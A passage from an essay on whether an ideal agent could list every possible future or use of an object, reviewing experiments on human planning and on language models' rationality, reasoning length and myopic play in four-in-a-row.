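Roli and colleagues compare a program to a set of LEGO bricks, which can make a vast number of models but fit together only in fixed ways. Somebody with sticky tape and a cutter can make things that no list of brick combinations includes. They think robots are limited in the same way as the bricks. A robot that wants to open coconuts might bump into an engine block and find that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this matters to its goal and that moving to the left doesn't.

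The step from the second premise to the fourth is doubtful. One use may not follow from another, but both can follow from the block's shape, weight and hardness. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to crack coconuts if it knew about the block's sharp corners, knew that coconuts are breakable and had a rule about breaking things, though they don't count this as discovering something new. But a program can be given an object's physical properties without being given a list of its uses. The programmers who built the chess tablebases didn't list every trap a player could set, yet the tables include every trap in the endings they cover. Similarly, a detailed physical model could represent LEGO bricks cut into new shapes without anyone listing those shapes.

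They could reply that a physical model doesn't show an agent which properties matter. That is a serious problem for a robot that has to search at random, but less serious for an ideal agent, which could simulate every action in its model and check whether the coconut opened. As long as it had a goal to check against, it wouldn't need the idea of a nutcracker beforehand.

AIXI also needs no list of uses, because its list of programs already covers any new use that shows up as a computable pattern in what it observes. The list of programs would have to grow only if the world did something that no program could produce. However, this reply relies on an agent that no computer can run.

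### Systems that add to their categories

Machine learning makes the idea of a fixed ontology harder to apply. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) describes a robot system called A4D, which stores a set of affordances and expands it when necessary. The system gives a task and a picture of an object to a model trained on images and text, and the model proposes affordances. Some, such as "movable", may already be in the stored set, while others, such as "traversable", may be new.

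Roli and colleagues anticipated the objection that learning systems can add categories. They answered that such a system's ontology is still implicit in its algorithm, its training and the goal its designers gave it. By this standard, though, any use that a machine finds could count as implicit in what it started with, and so could people's ideas, which depend on their brains and what they have learned. In the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a critic similarly objects to the claim that AI systems lack an internal history, arguing that a language model's weights retain the results of its training.

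Experiments could show how well machines find unusual uses for objects, but it would be hard to test for uses that nobody could have listed. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repurpose tools. Its instructions for describing an object's parts require six uses of each part, one normal and five for emergencies, and exclude uses too rare to matter in practice. An agent could do well on such a test without finding a use that isn't on the list.

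In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) puts more weight on goals, arguing that living things can set their own because they make and maintain themselves. In the podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), he discusses the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between living things and AI. These differences may be a good reason to doubt that a machine cares about anything, but a system whose builders gave it a goal could still have a complete list of possibilities.

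### No one can list them, or there is no list

The argument about uses can support either the conclusion that nobody could list all the possibilities or the conclusion that there is no definite set to list.

A set can be definite even if no algorithm can list its members. Every program either stops eventually or runs forever, so there is a definite set of programs that run forever. But no program can list all and only the members of that set, because we could use such a list to solve the halting problem. The uses of an engine block might likewise form a definite set even if no algorithm could find them all.

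In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) makes a similar distinction in reply to a different argument, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that machines can never match human intelligence. He says they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

Roli and colleagues argue for the stronger conclusion that new opportunities, and even new rules of interaction, come into existence over time. Castling didn't exist before people invented chess, so perhaps it wasn't yet a possible move. One can reply that it was already possible for people to invent chess and castle, though nobody had described this possibility. The examples of screwdrivers and engine blocks fit both views, because people would keep finding unexpected uses for them whether those uses were new or had only gone unnoticed.

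If there is a definite set of possibilities, the imaginary AI system would have the same kind of table that people use, only much larger. We could get the traveller's table from the system's by merging states, and Savage held that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. The system would never have to revise its list or leave room for the unexpected. But it would need to have thought of every discovery and invention in advance, including Columbus's finding a new continent. Columbus could plan for losing ships or turning back, but Karni and Vierø point out that he couldn't have included that discovery.

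If there is no definite set of possible futures, no AI system could know them all. It could still have complete knowledge of a closed domain. Binmore notes that a game is a small world almost by definition, since its rules determine what can happen. In the open world, a system with a complete list of possible futures might be unable to confirm that the list was complete, because its probabilities would add up to 1 even if it had missed one.

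## What experiments show about people and present AI systems

Board games and laboratory puzzles are closed domains, so a player's possible futures form a definite list, but it is usually too long to search. Psychologists use these tasks to find out which futures people consider. Computer scientists have run similar tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### Stopping at a large loss

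In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. On each trial, the volunteers made between two and eight moves from a random starting box and tried to earn as much as possible. The number of possible sequences rose from four for two moves to 256 for eight.

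The largest gain was always 140. The largest loss was 140 for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 70 for the rest. If a loss of 70 comes before a gain of 140, the two together are worth 70, but someone who stops thinking at the loss never counts the gain.

People often stop looking ahead when they reach a large loss. A model that compared every sequence to its end predicted 77% of the volunteers' moves. The best model predicted 91%. In that model, people may stop looking ahead at any point, are especially likely to stop after a large loss, and are drawn to boxes that have brought good results in the past. It estimated that 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. The volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this didn't explain why they tended to stop at large losses.

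Skipping branches saves effort. It cost nothing in the group with losses of 140, because some equally good sequence always avoided the large loss. It cost money in the other groups, most of all in the group with losses of 70. If people weighed the benefit of looking further against the effort, they should have skipped branches less often where doing so cost more. But Huys and colleagues found no such difference between the groups.

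The volunteers therefore fit neither the ideal model nor the resource-rational one. An ideal agent would compare all 256 sequences, and a resource-rational agent would change which ones it skipped when the stakes changed. Huys and colleagues see the volunteers' habit as a reflex, like that of pigeons that keep pecking at a light that signals food even when pecking prevents the food from coming.

One could reply that stopping at bad news may be a good rule in everyday life, and that working out when to suspend it also takes effort. Each volunteer saw only one size of large loss, so none of them could have noticed the rule's results getting worse.

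### Choosing what to look at

People adapt better when they can see what they have already worked out. Psychologists who study resource-rational planning ran four experiments in which people planned by clicking on a screen, and analysed the results of 777 participants. In one experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each spot in the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Before moving, people could click on spots to uncover their values, starting with those next to the spider. They had to wait three seconds after each click.

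The researchers calculated the best strategy for somebody who wants points but dislikes clicking. That person should mostly explore the path that looks best so far, and stop when it is well ahead of the next best, because further clicks are then unlikely to change the choice. People did something similar, clicking on a path that looked best so far 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. On average, they earned 4.94 points more than random clicking would have, and 0.92 points less than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks.

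Other experiments changed where the large values were. When the large values were at the start of each path, people compared the starts of several paths. When they were at the end, people tended to follow one path to its end, even if it began with a small loss. When free to click anywhere, people looked at the ends first. No single fixed rule matched what people did in all these webs.

People still differed from the best strategy in two ways. When large values could be anywhere and people could click on any spot, they followed the order of travel 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the best strategy. This preference worsened their results only slightly. They also gave too little weight to how big a lead the best path had when they decided whether to stop.

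These people may have been more flexible than the volunteers with the six boxes because every value they uncovered in the web stayed on the screen, while the volunteers had to add up gains and losses in their heads. The spider experiments therefore show how well people choose what to examine when they don't have to remember what they have already found, which makes the task easier than most planning.

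### Looking further ahead with practice

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game like noughts and crosses on a board with four rows and nine columns. The first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, so nobody can search them all.

The researchers couldn't observe people's thinking directly, so they fitted a computer model to their moves. The model scores positions by patterns such as three in a row, searches the most promising moves and replies, drops weak branches, and sometimes omits a pattern. It predicted 40.8% of the moves in games among 40 people. In an eye-tracking experiment with 10 people, the squares the model searched were similar to those the players looked at.

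Planning depth is the number of moves in the model's best line of play, counting moves by both players. Most estimates were between 4 and 6. In a learning experiment, 30 people played the game in five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their ratings rose by 90 points in total. A player rated 90 points above an opponent should score about 63% against them. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of the 90 points and fewer oversights for 46. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, depth also rose, by about one move per hundred games.

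The trend is more certain than the estimated depths. Players' own reports and some earlier studies suggest that people look less far ahead than these estimates indicate. A version of the model that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change also gives lower estimates. Beginners seem to search less deeply than experts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that beginners quickly imagine how play might go, without looking very far ahead. The expert model in that study looks about five moves ahead.

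Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, the players planned further ahead but played no better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit. A resource-rational player who placed any value on the extra seconds would have moved sooner.

### Whether language models maximise expected utility

Testing an agent's choices against expected utility theory doesn't require knowing its goals in advance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who analysed the story of Holmes and Moriarty, proved that an agent's preferences fit some set of utilities if they meet four conditions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on each condition:

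| Condition | What it requires | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | Offer $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then swap the order. The answer should stay the same. |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Ask about all three pairs. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Compare a sure $20 with a gamble between $30 and $10, and vary the odds. The preference should switch only once. |
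| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third result doesn't change which is better | Compare $30 with $20, then compare a 67% chance of each, with $10 otherwise. |

Models from several families met these conditions more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, which developers call "thinking".

Tak and colleagues also measured how one small model, Qwen3-4B, responds to risk. They offered it a sure amount S or a probability p of winning G, and fitted its choices to this formula:

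P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ × (pG − S) + b))

P(gamble) is the probability that the model takes the gamble, pG − S is how much more the gamble is worth on average than the sure amount, τ is how strongly the choice depends on that difference, and b is any general tendency to choose gambles. For example, the model might choose between a sure $20 and a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-4B switched almost completely to the gamble as soon as its average value exceeded the sure amount.

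Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds, even though the instructions gave no reason to think the unknown odds were worse. Many people have the same preference. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled.

These tests measure several things at once. For the last two conditions, the models were instructed to maximise their money, so they could pass by following that instruction and doing the arithmetic correctly. "Incomparable" counts as a failure on the completeness test, but if Chang is right about hard choices, a model might give that answer because it had recognised a hard choice.

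A model's written reasoning may not explain its choice either. When Qwen3-4B was offered $20 or $30, it wrote that it had no preferences and that the correct answer was probably "Indifferent", but then it chose the $30.

Other tests have had mixed results. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) used questionnaires from several fields and found a high level of rationality overall, especially in larger models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarises earlier work in which larger models mostly satisfied expected utility theory. It also describes a 2026 test that found widespread violations of the four conditions. As in Tak and colleagues' tests, models that reasoned longer did better.

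Researchers have also made language models lose money through inconsistent preferences. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an option for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It then has A again and is $3 poorer.

Consistency doesn't guarantee good choices, because the probabilities may be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts whose profit depended on succeeding at a task. All the models were averse to risk, and their choices came close to maximising expected utility given their own estimates of success. A model that overestimated its chances could therefore choose consistently and still accept contracts that lost money, like the traveller who takes Route B wrongly believing that the bridge is open 80% of the time.

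### Too much thinking and too little

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Researchers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Since every token takes time and computing power, a well-designed model should write more when more reasoning is likely to improve its answer.

*Think How to Think* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B, which gives short answers, with a version of it that learned to reason from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version wrote about four times as much on both GSM8K, a set of easy maths problems, and MATH-500, a harder set. Its accuracy was 5.3% higher on the easy problems and 22.4% higher on the hard ones. The short-answer model also solved 89.9% of the easy problems that the reasoning version got right, so most of the extra text on those problems was unnecessary.

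*When2Think* (2026) found that a reasoning model of this kind used an average of 1,199 tokens even on the easiest problems in MATH-500. Models can waste computation on hard problems too. On the hardest problems in the set, a model trained to adjust its effort used 2,276 fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

Reasoning models can also abandon promising ideas before developing them, which researchers call "underthinking" even though the answers are long. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises evidence that on difficult tests, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more changes of approach. This comparison doesn't prove that changing approach caused the mistakes, because harder problems would lead to more of both. *SteadyThought* (2026) treats some changes of approach as necessary and aims to train models to continue with the promising ideas.

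*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) tested a tool-using AI agent on MATH-500 and on GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants. The same agent sometimes reasoned too much and sometimes too little. When it reasoned too much, it took longer and used more tools without doing correspondingly better. It gave wrong or incomplete answers when it reasoned too little.

More reasoning can make answers worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes studies in which performance rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. One explanation is that mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, 10 steps contain no mistakes about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37%. This problem is different from wasting computation, because an agent that judged its own reasoning correctly would ignore any result it had no reason to trust.

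It is harder to say how far these models are from the optimum. In the spider experiment, each click had a fixed delay, and the researchers could calculate the best strategy. The MATH-500 studies instead compare models with each other. They show that some models could reach the same accuracy with less text, but the ideal length also depends on how much a correct answer is worth and how much each token costs.

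### People and language models at the same game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row, the same game van Opheusden and colleagues used. Each pair of models played four games, 1,404 in total. The players included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Some companies provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to list every move and reply that each model considered.

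| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers measured planning | Inferred it from moves | Read it in the written reasoning |
| Moves ahead | 4 to 6 | 1.00 to 3.48, depending on the model |
| What went with stronger play | Looking further ahead and overlooking less | Considering more first moves |
| What predicted moves better | A search through later moves and replies | The position right after the player's own move |

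The last row is the most surprising, because the language models did write about later moves. Suppose move X leads to a position that looks worth 5 but falls to 1 after the opponent's best reply, while move Y leads to one that looks worth 3 and falls to 2. A player who considers the replies chooses Y, while one who looks only at the next position chooses X. Chen and colleagues found that, for every model they analysed, they could predict moves better by assuming that the model looked only at the next position than by assuming that it considered replies. When the two assumptions gave different predictions, only the next-position assumption was right on 1,236 turns, and only the reply assumption on 512. Removing parts of the written reasoning also suggested that the models relied mostly on what they wrote about the next move.

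Considering more possibilities did help. GPT-OSS-120B examined more moves and won more often when it had a larger reasoning budget but was otherwise unchanged.

The difference in depth is less certain than it looks. The figure for people comes from a model fitted to their moves, and people's own reports suggest smaller numbers. The figure for language models is closer to such a report, since it counts only what they wrote down, and they might also examine moves without writing about them. The comparison of what predicts each group's moves is more reliable, but it applies only to the models named here, which date from 2025. Newer models may make better use of what they write.

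Neither people nor language models can search the whole game, and both can spend time on thinking that doesn't improve their choice. People, particularly inexperienced ones, overlook patterns on the board, whereas a language model can write out a long line of play and then choose a move that doesn't reflect it.

According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, expert players probably examine far fewer positions than game-playing AI systems, and the brain uses much less energy than modern AI. But even those systems leave most possible chess positions unexamined.

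### A perfect player for comparison

Some of these tests give an agent complete knowledge of one small choice. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a sure $20 or a 40% chance of $55, they told it every outcome and its probability. But the researchers had worked these out for the model, and there were only two options. They also examined only the model's answers, so a program that looked up stored answers could have passed the tests.

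van Opheusden and colleagues came closer to the imaginary AI system when they built a perfect player for four-in-a-row. It always makes a correct move and picks at random when several moves are equally good. It predicted people's moves less accurately than the model with limited search, which is more evidence that people don't play perfectly. The experiment couldn't reveal how a perfect player chooses, because the researchers had written the rule it follows. Whether following that rule counts as deciding is a question about what a decision is, and watching more games wouldn't answer it.
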